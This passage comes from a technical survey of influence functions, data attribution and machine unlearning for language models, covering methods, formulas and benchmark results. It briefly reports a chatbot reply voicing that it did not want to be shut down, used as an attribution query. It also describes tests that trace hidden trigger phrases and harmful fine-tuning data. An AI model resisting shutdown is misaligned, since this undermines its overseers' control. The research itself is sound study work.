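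The derivation assumes that the training loss has a single minimum and that training reached it. Neural networks usually meet neither condition. Many sets of parameters fit the data about equally well, and developers often stop training early to save compute or avoid overfitting. The Hessian can then have zero eigenvalues, which means it has no inverse, or negative eigenvalues, which means the parameters are not at a minimum.

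The standard remedy is to replace $H$ with the Gauss–Newton Hessian $G$, which is computed as if the network's outputs were a linear function of its parameters and never has negative eigenvalues. Damping then adds a small positive number $\lambda$ to every eigenvalue, so the formula uses $(G+\lambda I)^{-1}$, where $I$ is the identity matrix.

These changes also alter what the formula estimates. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) divided the gap between influence estimates and retraining into five parts. Three come from the set-up: the formula starts from the trained parameters while retraining starts from scratch, damping keeps the parameters close to their original values, and the original training stopped short of a minimum. The other two are errors from using a linear approximation and from inverting the matrix only approximately.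 In their experiments, which mostly used small networks, the first three parts accounted for most of the gap.

Bae and colleagues therefore proposed a different target, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Write $\theta^s$ for the parameters where training stopped and $f(\theta,x_i)$ for the network's output on training input $x_i$. The PBRF is the set of parameters that minimises

$$
\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n D\big(f(\theta,x_i),f(\theta^s,x_i)\big)-\frac1n L(z,\theta)+\frac\lambda2\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2 .
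$$

The first term penalises changes in the model's predictions on the training data, where $D$ measures the size of a change. The second rewards a higher loss on the removed example, and the third keeps the parameters near their old values.

In the four-number case with $\lambda=0.5$, the PBRF is 2.8. The damped influence formula gives $4-1.5/1.5=3$, which is closer to the PBRF than to the retraining result of 2. Bae and colleagues found the same pattern in image classifiers trained on handwritten digits. For a simple feed-forward network, the estimated changes in test loss had a correlation of −0.55 with the changes from retraining from scratch and 0.98 with the changes under the PBRF. For ResNet-20, a deeper network, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.81. In a two-layer transformer they trained on text, stopping training early contributed most to the difference between the influence estimates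 and retraining.

Bae et al. argue that the PBRF is often the more useful target, for instance when searching for mislabelled examples, because further training can change a model for reasons unrelated to the removed example. But strict unlearning requires knowing what a retrained model would do, and an estimate that closely matches the PBRF does not reliably predict that.

### Approximating the Hessian

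A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with $10^{18}$ entries, far too many to store. Gradient similarity, the approximation that takes the least compute, replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix and compares the two gradients directly. A variant called TracIn adds up these comparisons at several points during training, weighted by the size of the training steps. More accurate methods such as LiSSA approximate the product of the inverse Hessian and a gradient iteratively. They can take thousands of steps for each query, and every step takes at least as much compute as calculating a gradient.

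K-FAC (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature) makes the inverse affordable by treating each layer separately. For one token, the gradient of a layer's weight matrix is $\delta a^\top$, where $a$ is the layer's input and $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss at the layer's output. K-FAC assumes that $a$ and $\delta$ are statistically independent, so it can average them separately and approximate the layer's part of $G$ by

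$$
G_{\text{layer}}\approx A\otimes S,\qquad A=\mathbb E[aa^\top],\quad S=\mathbb E[\delta\delta^\top].
$$

The symbol $\otimes$ denotes the Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of the first matrix by the whole second matrix. Applying the inverse to a gradient matrix $V$ only requires computing $S^{-1}VA^{-1}$. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full block would have about 281 trillion entries, while $A$ and $S$ would have about 17 million each.

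EK-FAC keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but remeasures the curvature along each one using actual gradients. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used it on language models with up to 52 billion parameters, when the largest previous application of influence functions had been to a vision model with 300 million. Remeasuring the curvature may matter little in practice, since Sindlinger and colleagues found a rank correlation of at least 0.97 between K-FAC and EK-FAC scores on a small set of queries.

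Even when the inverse takes little compute, influence functions still require a gradient for every training example, and computing these for a full training corpus takes about as much compute as the original training. Grosse and colleagues stored each query's gradient in compressed form so that they could use each training gradient for many queries, and scanned at least 10 million passages. The scores suggested that outputs drew on many examples. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query.

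In the same study, the most influential passages changed with model size. One example was a chatbot's reply that it did not want to be shut down. For an 810-million-parameter model, the top passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply but had little to do with its meaning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage was a story in which a ship's computer pleads with its crew to stay.

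Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against the PBRF because retraining would have taken too much compute. On the 810-million-parameter model, EK-FAC matched the PBRF about as well as LiSSA did, and better than plain gradient similarity. This agreement supports their approximation of the damped formula but does not test whether the formula predicts the effect of retraining.

Two other methods estimate curvature from compressed gradients. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) treats the network near its trained parameters as a linear model whose inputs are gradients compressed by random projection. It builds on a formula for logistic regression that includes the Newton correction from the four-number example, and averages the results over several trained models. TrackStar, a 2025 method that Sindlinger and colleagues describe, averages the products $gg^\top$ of compressed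 gradients $g$ and uses the result in place of the Hessian. It combines the average for training examples with the average for queries so that directions common to most queries count for less. It also scales all gradients to the same length so that a few examples with very large gradients don't dominate the ranking.

### Following the whole training run

All the methods so far, apart from TracIn, work from finished models. Another approach differentiates through the training process. Suppose the four-number model starts at 0 and takes one step halfway to the mean, stopping at 2. The number 10 contributed $\frac12\cdot\frac{10}{4}=1.25$ to that step, so without it the parameter would have been 0.75. At 2, the gradient for the number 10 is $-8$, so the ordinary formula predicts that the parameter would have been 0 without it. The formula fails here because it assumes training had reached the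 minimum.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, do this for real training runs. They give every training example a weight $w_i$, normally 1, which scales its gradient whenever it appears in a batch. The loss on a query at the end of training is then a function $f(w)$ of all the weights, and its first-order approximation is

$$
f(w)\approx f(\mathbf 1)+\sum_i\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}(w_i-1).
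$$

Setting $w_i=0$ removes example $i$. To find the derivatives, MAGIC starts from the query's loss at the end of training and works backwards, one training step at a time. At each step it records how the example weights in that batch affected the final loss, then passes the derivative back to the step before. A procedure called REPLAY avoids storing the model's state at every step. SOURCE, an earlier method, approximates the same backward recursion that MAGIC computes exactly. MAGIC still has the error from the linear approximation in the formula above, but it needs no Hessian and doesn't require training to have reached a minimum.

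MAGIC also makes a narrower prediction than most methods. Because training involves chance, an attribution method can usually predict only the average result of retraining. Ilyas and Engstrom fix the starting parameters and the order of the data, so only the choice of examples can change the result. They can then predict how this particular model would have turned out without certain examples.

### Datamodels and the linear datamodelling score

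A more direct way to learn the effect of training data is to retrain many times. A datamodel is a simple function, usually linear, that predicts a model's output from the list of examples it trained on. To build one for a single query, researchers draw random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ of the training data, train a model on each, and record its output $y_j$ on the query. They then choose one weight per training example, collected in a vector $\beta$, to minimise

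$$
\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\big(\beta^\top\mathbf 1_{S_j}-y_j\big)^2+\lambda\|\beta\|_1,
$$

where $\mathbf 1_{S_j}$ has a one for each example in the subset and a zero for every other. The last term pushes most of the weights towards zero. An accurate datamodel can require tens or even hundreds of thousands of training runs, so Park and colleagues treat it as an ideal that is usually unaffordable.

Researchers use the same idea to test methods that need less computation. To calculate the linear datamodelling score (LDS), they again train models on random subsets. For each subset, they predict the output by adding up the attribution method's scores for the examples in it. The LDS is the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs, averaged over queries. A score of 1 means that the method ranks the subsets correctly, and a score near 0 means that it does no better than chance. Park and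 colleagues found that TRAK could match datamodels on this measure with a hundredth to a thousandth of the computation, both for an image classifier and for BERT, an older language model, trained to judge whether a sentence answers a question.

The LDS only tests whether a method's predictions are in the right order, so a method can score 1 even if all its predictions are far too small. It also uses random subsets, which rarely single out the documents behind one fact. If researchers repeatedly removed a random 1% of the million documents in the Vanholt example, nearly nine in ten of the removed subsets would include none of the twelve documents that say Trieste. A high LDS therefore doesn't show that a method can predict what would happen if all twelve were removed.

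### Accuracy on language models

Published results on language models range from near-total failure to near-perfect prediction. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) report the poor results in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, on data containing examples they believed were influential. In one test, 20 harmful examples were mixed with harmless ones, and the task was to trace a harmful reply back to them. In others, an example counted as correct if it shared the query's category or hidden trigger phrase. The table shows how often, for Llama-2-7B, each method's top example was of the expected kind. DataInf is another approximation of the inverse Hessian, and RepSim compares the model's internal representations of two texts without using gradients.

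| Method | Harmful data, 50% of the set | Harmful data, 8% of the set | Emotion categories | Arithmetic categories | Five trigger phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 95.0% | 0.1% | 26.7% | 98.0% | 42.6% |
| LiSSA | 95.0% | 0.3% | 27.2% | 98.0% | 42.6% |
| DataInf | 92.5% | 7.3% | 33.2% | 99.0% | 26.0% |
| RepSim | 97.5% | 97.7% | 88.5% | 100% | 100% |

One reason Li and colleagues give for the failures is that damping can overwhelm a Hessian with little curvature in most directions, making the inverse of the damped Hessian almost a multiple of the identity matrix. This fits the table, where the results for LiSSA and gradient similarity are almost the same. Another reason is that gradients became unreliable as fine-tuning converged.

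The third reason, that changes in parameters do not track changes in behaviour, has weaker support. Harmless and harmful fine-tuning moved the parameters by the same distance, 0.13, but only the harmful fine-tuning made the model comply with most harmful requests. However, the influence formula also depends on the direction of a change, so two changes of equal length can have very different effects on a query.

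The tests also assume that the most influential example is of the same kind as the query. This is plausible for trigger phrases, but a model could have learned the format of a harmful reply from a harmless list of instructions. Li and colleagues partly checked this by fine-tuning new models on the examples each method selected. On the emotion and grammar tasks, the examples from RepSim produced better models than those from influence functions, while on arithmetic all the methods did about equally well. This shows which examples are useful for training, but not whether a method's scores predict the effect of removing particular examples.

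Ilyas and Engstrom tested that prediction directly. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B, also with LoRA, on a mixture of instruction datasets, then removed random 1% subsets, retrained, and compared the actual losses on exam questions with the predicted ones. MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than random guessing. MAGIC's predictions were also close to the actual losses in size, whereas the other two methods were off by orders of magnitude. On an image classifier, MAGIC scored 0.96 and existing methods scored 0.25. MAGIC's accuracy fell as the share of data removed grew towards 20%, as expected of a straight-line approximation.

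Both papers found that common influence methods do badly on fine-tuned language models, though they measured different things. MAGIC's advantage comes partly from its exact derivative and partly from its setting, where the seed and data order are fixed and retraining therefore has no random variation. TRAK and EK-FAC do not use the details of the particular run, so this test is harder for them than predicting an average over many runs.

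MAGIC is accurate, but each query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, while TRAK and EK-FAC can reuse most of their computation across many queries. For one image-classifier query, MAGIC took 15 minutes and the other two took 20 to 100 times as long, but MAGIC becomes the slower method as the number of queries grows. For a model trained from scratch on the million documents, a single question about Vanholt would take as much computation as several more training runs. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes a method meant to reduce this computation by recovering the derivatives for many queries together.

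MAGIC also needs a smooth training process, in which changing an example's weight slightly changes its effect only slightly. Many standard training procedures are not smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom found that they could often avoid this problem by starting the analysis after a few hundred training steps, but the scores then leave out everything the model learned in those steps.

For training from scratch, the best evidence comes from methods that need less compute. Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contained a given grammatical construction. For test sentences that only the model with the full data got right, they checked whether the most influential training sentences contained the construction. To focus on grammar, they ranked training sentences by how much more each one supported the correct test sentence than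 a nearly identical wrong one.

For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten contained the construction, but for reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself", at most 30% did. BM25, a standard keyword search, scored 100% on reflexives. Many of the top sentences that lacked the construction were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn which pronoun goes with "boy". K-FAC did best on all four constructions and gradient similarity was consistently the weakest, so the approximation of the Hessian mattered here, unlike in most of the fine-tuning tests by Li and colleagues. Facts were harder to trace than most of the constructions, since at most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both parts of the fact.

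## How do unlearning methods remove data or knowledge?

An unlearning method has to change the model, unlike an influence function. The surest way is to retrain the model on the retain set, and one approach organises the original training so that only a small part has to be repeated. Most methods for language models instead adjust the trained model, aiming to bring it close to what retraining would have produced.

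### Exact removal by design

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. It works as follows:

1. The developer splits the training data into shards, so that each example belongs to exactly one.
2. Each shard trains its own sub-model, with no exchange between sub-models.
3. Within a shard, the data arrive one slice at a time, and the developer saves the parameters before each new slice.
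4. To answer a query, all the sub-models make a prediction and the system combines them, for instance by majority vote.

To delete an example under SISA, the developer takes the sub-model trained on it, returns to the parameters saved before training on the slice of data containing the example, and retrains from there without it. The other sub-models were not trained on the example, so the removal is exact when judged against a new run of SISA without the example. Such a run may be less accurate than a single model trained on all the data.

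Bourtoule and colleagues tested SISA on classifiers, with 20 shards of 50 slices each. For eight deletion requests on a dataset of shopping records, it was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. For 39 requests on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it was only 1.36 times as fast, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points. The speedup was small because 39 random requests would affect about 17 of the 20 shards. Starting every sub-model from a model already trained on other data reduced the accuracy loss to about two points, but then SISA can't delete anything from that earlier data.

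This design suits language models poorly. They need very large amounts of text, and each sub-model would train on only a twentieth of it. Generating each token of a reply would require running 20 models. With 50 slices per shard, the developer would also have to store 1,000 sets of parameters, or about 14 terabytes for sub-models of seven billion parameters at two bytes each. Deletion requests can also affect many shards at once, which *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) lists among SISA's limitations. If the million documents in the Vanholt example were assigned to shards at random, her twelve would fall in about nine of the 20, and nearly half the sub-models would need retraining. Grouping documents by owner would help, but the developer would have to do so before training, and SISA can't be applied to a model that was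 trained without it.

### Gradient ascent

Many approximate methods fine-tune the finished model to minimise a sum of two terms,

$$
\ell_F(\theta)+\lambda\,\ell_R(\theta).
$$

The forget loss $\ell_F$ is an average over the forget set and falls as the model forgets. The retain loss $\ell_R$ is usually the ordinary training loss on retained examples, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The methods differ mainly in their choice of forget loss.

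Gradient ascent is the simplest unlearning method. It drops the retain loss and reverses the sign of the training loss, so the forget loss for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ is $\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$. The idea is that if training lowered the loss on the examples to be forgotten, raising it again should undo the training. But this objective specifies only which answer should become less likely, not what a retrained model would output instead.

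Gradient ascent also has no natural stopping point. A language model computes a score for each possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities. If a token has probability $p$, the derivative of $\log p$ with respect to that token's score is $1-p$. The push on the token therefore shrinks as ordinary training raises $p$ toward 1, but grows as gradient ascent lowers $p$, from 0.1 at $p = 0.9$ to 0.999 at $p = 0.001$. Gradient ascent pushes hardest on examples the model has already forgotten, and it does so by changing parameters that the model uses for everything else.

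In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) used gradient ascent to remove two of TOFU's 200 invented authors. The model matched the retrained model best at the sixth step, and then the match deteriorated sharply. Its general usefulness also fell quickly, and its output turned to gibberish. They called this catastrophic collapse. Stopping early can prevent it, but they found no pattern in when to stop.

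Gradient difference adds the retain loss, usually with $\lambda=1$. This helps, but the forget term can still come to dominate because it can fall without limit, while the retain term can't go below zero. Maini and colleagues also tried a version that keeps the model's predictions on retained examples close to the original ones. After two passes through the forget set, one model described an author as having a successful series "behind running running running". With gradient difference, answers about the other invented authors, which were closest to the target, got worse fastest, those about real authors more slowly, and those about general facts hardly at all.

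### NPO and SimNPO

Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues introduced, gives the forget loss a lower limit. It comes from direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. NPO treats each answer in the forget set as the worse reply and leaves out the better one. With $p_{\text{ref}}$ for the probability under the model before unlearning, its loss on one example is

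$$
\ell_{\text{NPO}}=\frac2\beta\log\!\left(1+\left(\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\!\beta}\right).
$$

This loss can't fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by a weight,

$$
w=\frac{2\,p_\theta^{\,\beta}}{p_\theta^{\,\beta}+p_{\text{ref}}^{\,\beta}}.
$$

The weight is 1 at the start and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. With $\beta=0.1$, a common setting, it is 0.67 when the answer's probability has fallen to a thousandth of its original value. If each token of a 20-token answer becomes ten times less likely, the whole answer becomes $10^{20}$ times less likely and the weight falls to about 0.02, so training on that example has little further effect. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight stays close to 1 and NPO approaches gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a simple logistic classifier, the parameters'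 distance from their starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests on Llama-2-7B, NPO with a retain loss was the only method that could make the model forget 10% of TOFU's authors while passing the benchmark's statistical test and keeping most of the model's usefulness. Up to a point, giving the retain loss more weight also improved the match with the retrained model. They suggest that the retain loss preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the specific fact. A retrained model behaves similarly, since it has learned the form from answers about the other authors but fills in the wrong details.

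NPO measures progress against the original model, and Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, argued that this is the wrong yardstick. A given relative drop may be more than necessary for an answer that the model barely knew, and too little for one it had memorised. At the start, all the weights are also close to 1, so NPO initially behaves like gradient ascent. Their method, SimNPO, drops the original model and uses the answer's length in tokens, $|y|$. In its standard form the loss is

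$$
\ell_{\text{SimNPO}}=\frac2\beta\log\!\left(1+p_\theta(y\mid x)^{\beta/|y|}\right).
$$

The quantity $p_\theta(y\mid x)^{1/|y|}$ is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, so the push now depends on how well the model still predicts the answer. Short answers receive a stronger push at first, which matters because NPO removed them less effectively. On TOFU's forget quality, where 1 means no detectable difference from a retrained model, NPO scored 0.58 on the shorter half of the answers and 0.81 on the longer half.

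When the model had to forget 5% of the authors in TOFU, forget quality was 0.99 with SimNPO and 0.79 with NPO. SimNPO also considerably damaged knowledge the model was supposed to keep. On questions about the remaining authors, the overlap between its answers and the correct ones fell from 0.98 to 0.54, while the retrained model scored 0.97. TOFU's combined measure of usefulness fell only from 0.62 to 0.58 because it is a harmonic mean of nine numbers, which depends mostly on the lowest, and several of these were below 0.5 before unlearning began.

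### Scrambled representations and trained refusals

Other methods change how the model processes the forgotten material, or train it to decline. RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) appeared in 2024 together with the WMDP benchmark. Let $h_\theta(x)$ be the hidden state at a chosen layer, $h_{\text{ref}}(x)$ the same state in the original model, $u$ a fixed random direction and $c$ a chosen length. RMU minimises

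$$
\mathbb E_{x\in F}\,\|h_\theta(x)-c\,u\|^2+\alpha\,\mathbb E_{x\in R}\,\|h_\theta(x)-h_{\text{ref}}(x)\|^2 .
$$

The first term pushes the hidden states of forget-set text towards a meaningless vector, which leaves little usable information for later layers. The second term, weighted by $\alpha$, keeps the hidden states of other text close to their original values. The objective does not involve a retrained model, and Ren and colleagues class RMU as a method for suppressing knowledge rather than removing it.

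In refusal training, a more direct method, Maini and colleagues paired each question in the forget set with one of 100 versions of "I don't know" and fine-tuned the model on these pairs together with retained examples. This minimizes the loss on both sets, as in ordinary training, so it doesn't diverge as gradient ascent does. However, Zhang and colleagues found that models trained this way also answered "I don't know" to common-sense questions.

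### Subtracting the effect of the data

The methods so far work only from the finished model. Developers usually also save checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters from earlier in training, and Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, use them in a method called model-state arithmetic. It starts from a checkpoint $\theta_0$ that the model reached before it saw the forget set. Fine-tuning this checkpoint on the forget set gives $\theta_1$, and the difference $\theta_1-\theta_0$ serves as an estimate of what the data did to the parameters. Separately, fine-tuning the same checkpoint $\theta_0$ on a sample of the retain set gives $\theta_2$. The unlearned model is

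$$
\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta-a\,(\theta_1-\theta_0)+b\,(\theta_2-\theta_0),
$$

where $\theta$ is the finished model and the developer tunes $a$ and $b$.

An older method, task vectors, also subtracts a difference but gets it by fine-tuning the finished model. That model has already been trained on the forget set, so Rezaei and colleagues expected the difference to be a poorer estimate, and their results support this. One of their tests, RESTOR, uses models trained on false statements about well-known people and other subjects, and checks whether unlearning restores the correct answers. Llama-3.1-8B answered 64.8% of the questions correctly without the false documents and 44.3% with them. Model-state arithmetic raised the score back to 64.0%, compared with 48.5% for NPO and 44.5% for task vectors.

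The checkpoint can come from well before the forget set. For OLMo-2-7B, which was trained on about four trillion tokens, checkpoints from up to a few hundred billion tokens earlier worked nearly as well as the latest one. With a checkpoint from 500 billion tokens into training, however, accuracy on the retained TOFU authors after unlearning was 64%, compared with 82% for the latest checkpoint. This limits the method for documents that a model saw early in training, because few useful checkpoints precede them.

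### What the benchmarks measure

TOFU compares the unlearned model with one trained without the forget set. For each question $q$ it calculates a truth ratio,

$$
R(q)=\frac{\text{average of }p(\hat a\mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}\text{ over several wrong answers }\hat a}{p(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}},
$$

where $\tilde a$ is a paraphrase of the correct answer. The ratio is low if the model prefers the truth. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then measures the largest gap between the two models' cumulative distributions of $R$. Forget quality is the test's p-value, roughly the chance of a gap at least this large if the two distributions were the same. Researchers usually count a value above 0.05 as a pass.

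Comparing whole distributions catches failures that an average would miss. In the tests by Fan and colleagues, gradient ascent produced the same average truth ratio as retraining, 0.66, but comparing the distributions gave a p-value of about two in a billion. Passing the test means only that it found no difference. With 40 questions, the smallest forget set, it detects only gaps above about 0.30, while with 400 questions it detects gaps of about 0.10. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) reports that forget quality changes considerably if the original answer replaces the paraphrase. Yoon and colleagues point out that some later papers use TOFU without the retrained model and count any failure to give the old answer as success.

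MUSE uses real text, including BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, set six criteria. The unlearned model should not reproduce the text, answer questions about it or reveal that the text was in its training data. It should also keep its other knowledge, cope with large forget sets and cope with repeated requests. The scores for reproduced text and answered questions measure word overlap, and lower counts as better. Only the privacy score compares the model with a retrained one. It uses membership inference, a test of whether given text was in the training data. Let $A$ be the share of pairs in which a forget-set passage looks less familiar to the model than an unseen passage of the same kind. The score is

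$$
\text{PrivLeak}=100\times\frac{A_{\text{unlearned}}-A_{\text{retrained}}}{A_{\text{retrained}}}.
$$

A retrained model typically has an $A$ of about 0.5, because both kinds of passage are new to it. A score near −100 means the forgotten text is still familiar to the model. A large positive score means the text is less familiar than unseen text, which also reveals that someone tried to remove it. Only one of the eight methods that Lee and colleagues tested avoided severe leakage.

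Different criteria can give opposite results for the same model. On MUSE's news articles, Fan and colleagues measured a PrivLeak of 109 for NPO, a clear sign of over-unlearning. Yet the model still scored 57 on questions about the articles, close to the original model's 63 and well above the retrained model's 33. NPO had made the exact text improbable but removed little of what the model had learned from it.

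RWKU and WMDP have no retrained model as a reference. RWKU tests what models still know about famous people after unlearning, using fill-in-the-blank prompts, questions, membership inference and adversarial prompts. According to *TULIP* (2026), WMDP contains 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in cybersecurity (1,987), biosecurity (1,273) and chemistry (408). Each question has four options, so the goal is accuracy close to 25%, and a general knowledge test checks for wider damage. Yoon and colleagues count both RWKU and WMDP as tests of suppression. A retrained model would be the wrong reference for WMDP anyway, because the goal is to remove hazardous knowledge whichever documents it came from.

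### One refusal, several verdicts

Suppose the developer trains the Vanholt model to refuse every question about Petra Vanholt. The table gives invented results for the question "Where was Petra Vanholt born?", with probabilities adjusted for answer length.

| | Original model | Retrained model | Refusal-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | "She was born in Trieste" | "She was born in Vienna" | "I don't know" |
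| Probability of the Trieste answer | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.024 |
| Average probability of wrong answers | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.0012 |
| Truth ratio | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Word overlap with the Trieste answer | 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 |

The refusal scores zero, the best possible result, on word overlap, which MUSE uses for its questions. The retrained model appears to have failed because four of the five words in its answer match the old answer, even though the city is wrong. TOFU's truth ratio gives the opposite result. Refusal training has lowered the probability of every birthplace by about the same factor, so the ratio is still 0.05, as in the original model. If the same happened on all the questions about her, the refusal-trained model would fail TOFU's test.

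On a WMDP-style multiple-choice test, which takes the most probable of four options as the answer, the model would still choose Trieste. MUSE's privacy test would probably also detect that the model was trained on the twelve documents, because the model learned to refuse questions without learning to assign the documents' text a lower probability.

Real refusal training shows a similar pattern. Fan and colleagues found an average truth ratio of 0.49 for the original model, 0.55 after refusal training and 0.66 after retraining. Forget quality was about 2 × 10⁻⁹.

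### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on TOFU, using the same code and 27 tuning trials for each. It combined three scores with a harmonic mean, which is low if any one score is low. The forgetting score is higher when the model shows less of the knowledge it was meant to forget, and the privacy score is based on membership inference. The table lists five of the eight methods.

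| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Retrained | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Refusal training | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 |

SimNPO ranked first because its level of forgetting was close to the retrained model's. Gradient difference forgot far more, which made its privacy score collapse, and NPO also forgot too much. The tuning procedure made this more likely because Dorna and colleagues chose settings by forgetting and utility alone. They left out privacy because checking it requires a retrained model, which a developer who needs unlearning doesn't have. Combining the scores in other ways gave very different rankings. None of the three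 scores measures whether the knowledge would return after further training.

Rezaei and colleagues compared methods by how closely their answers matched the retrained model's. For each question about a forgotten author, GPT-4o judged whether the unlearned model's reply was closest in meaning to the retrained model's answer, the true answer or one of several wrong answers. On OLMo-2-7B, RMU avoided the true answer 92% of the time but matched the retrained model only 8% of the time, largely because it often refused to answer. Model-state arithmetic, which is designed to imitate retraining, avoided the true answer 84% of the time and matched the retrained model 42% of the time when it used the latest checkpoint. The corresponding figures for NPO were 71% and 30%.

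RMU kept 94% accuracy on the retained authors in that test, which seems to conflict with its low utility in the table. This may be partly because Dorna and colleagues count the fluency of answers about forgotten authors toward utility, so garbled replies lower the score even if the model's other knowledge is intact.

The most recent of these comparisons, *EvoMU* (Batorski and Swoboda, 2026), automates the choice of loss. A language model with four billion parameters writes candidate loss functions as code. Each is used to fine-tune a model, and the language model then writes variations on the best ones. The winning losses differed considerably between TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, which suggests that no single loss suits every forget set. When the forget set was 5% of the authors in TOFU, the model trained with the best loss gave answers about the retained authors that had an overlap of 0.90 with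 the correct answers, compared with 0.54 for SimNPO.

Its success at forgetting is harder to judge. The search favored losses that gave low overlap with the forgotten answers, and the winning loss reduced this overlap to about zero. The retrained model's overlap was 0.39, so by the standard of retraining, the winning loss made the model forget too much.

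## What mathematics do the three share?

Model editing, influence functions and many unlearning methods all balance a wanted change against the damage it does elsewhere, and the curvature of the loss can measure that damage in every case. Suppose a model's parameters lie at a minimum of the loss on the data whose behaviour should stay the same. The gradient of this loss is zero there, so a small change $\Delta\theta$ raises the loss by about

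$$
\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^\top H\,\Delta\theta,
$$

where $H$ is the Hessian.

### The damage from changing one layer

Now let only one weight matrix $W$ change, by $\Delta$. K-FAC approximates this layer's part of the Hessian by $G\otimes A$, where $A=\mathbb E[aa^\top]$ comes from the layer's inputs $a$ and $G=\mathbb E[\delta\delta^\top]$ from the loss gradients $\delta$ at its output. (Here $G$ is the output factor, written $S$ above, not the whole Gauss–Newton Hessian.) To estimate $G$, Grosse and colleagues sample the next token from the model's own predictions instead of taking it from the training text. With this approximation, the damage becomes $\frac12\operatorname{tr}(G\Delta A\Delta^\top)$.

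ROME's key is the input to the matrix that ROME edits, so $A$ is the same matrix as $C$ in the ROME formula. If $G$ is the identity matrix, the damage is half of $\operatorname{tr}(\Delta C\Delta^\top)$, the quantity that ROME minimises. *Moir* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that the matrix MEMIT and AlphaEdit estimate from Wikipedia is K-FAC's input factor for that text.

### Two updates side by side

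The edit should be the least damaging $\Delta$ that satisfies ROME's condition $\Delta k_*=r$, with $r=v_*-Wk_*$. The Lagrange method used for ROME gives $G\Delta A=\Lambda k_*^\top$, so $\Delta=G^{-1}\Lambda\,(A^{-1}k_*)^\top$. Substituting this into $\Delta k_*=r$ gives $G^{-1}\Lambda=r/(k_*^\top A^{-1}k_*)$, so $\Delta$ does not depend on $G$.

For removal, take a training example that consists of a single token, with input $a$ and output gradient $\delta$. To first order, the change $\Delta$ raises the loss on this example by $\delta^\top\Delta a$. The example had a weight of $1/n$ in training, so removing it means minimising

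$$
\tfrac12\operatorname{tr}(G\Delta A\Delta^\top)-\tfrac1n\,\delta^\top\Delta a .
$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $G\Delta A=\frac1n\delta a^\top$. The two solutions are

$$
\Delta_{\text{edit}}=\frac{r\,(A^{-1}k_*)^\top}{k_*^\top A^{-1}k_*},\qquad
\Delta_{\text{removal}}=\frac1n\,(G^{-1}\delta)\,(A^{-1}a)^\top .
$$

The second update is the influence formula's parameter shift, restricted to one layer. Both updates have rank one, and when $k_*=a$ they have the same right-hand factor apart from scale, so they affect the same inputs. Their left-hand factors differ, since $r$ encodes the answer someone chose for the edit, while $\delta$ encodes the model's error on the example being removed.

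$G$ matters only for removal because the edit fixes the layer's whole output for $k_*$ in advance. Removal has no target output, so $G$ determines which output directions move most.

Suppose the input at Petra Vanholt's name in one of the twelve documents about her matches ROME's key. The edit then moves the layer's output towards one that produces "Graz". The removal moves the output away from whatever made the document's text likely, but no term in the formula specifies a replacement for "Trieste". The size of $r$ depends on how large a change the new answer requires, whereas $\delta$ shrinks as the model gets better at predicting the document.

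The earlier two-by-two example had $A=\mathrm{diag}(4,1)$, $k_*=(1,1)$ and $r=(0,1)$. For a removal with the same input, let $G=\mathrm{diag}(1,4)$ and $\delta=(-1,1)$. Then

$$
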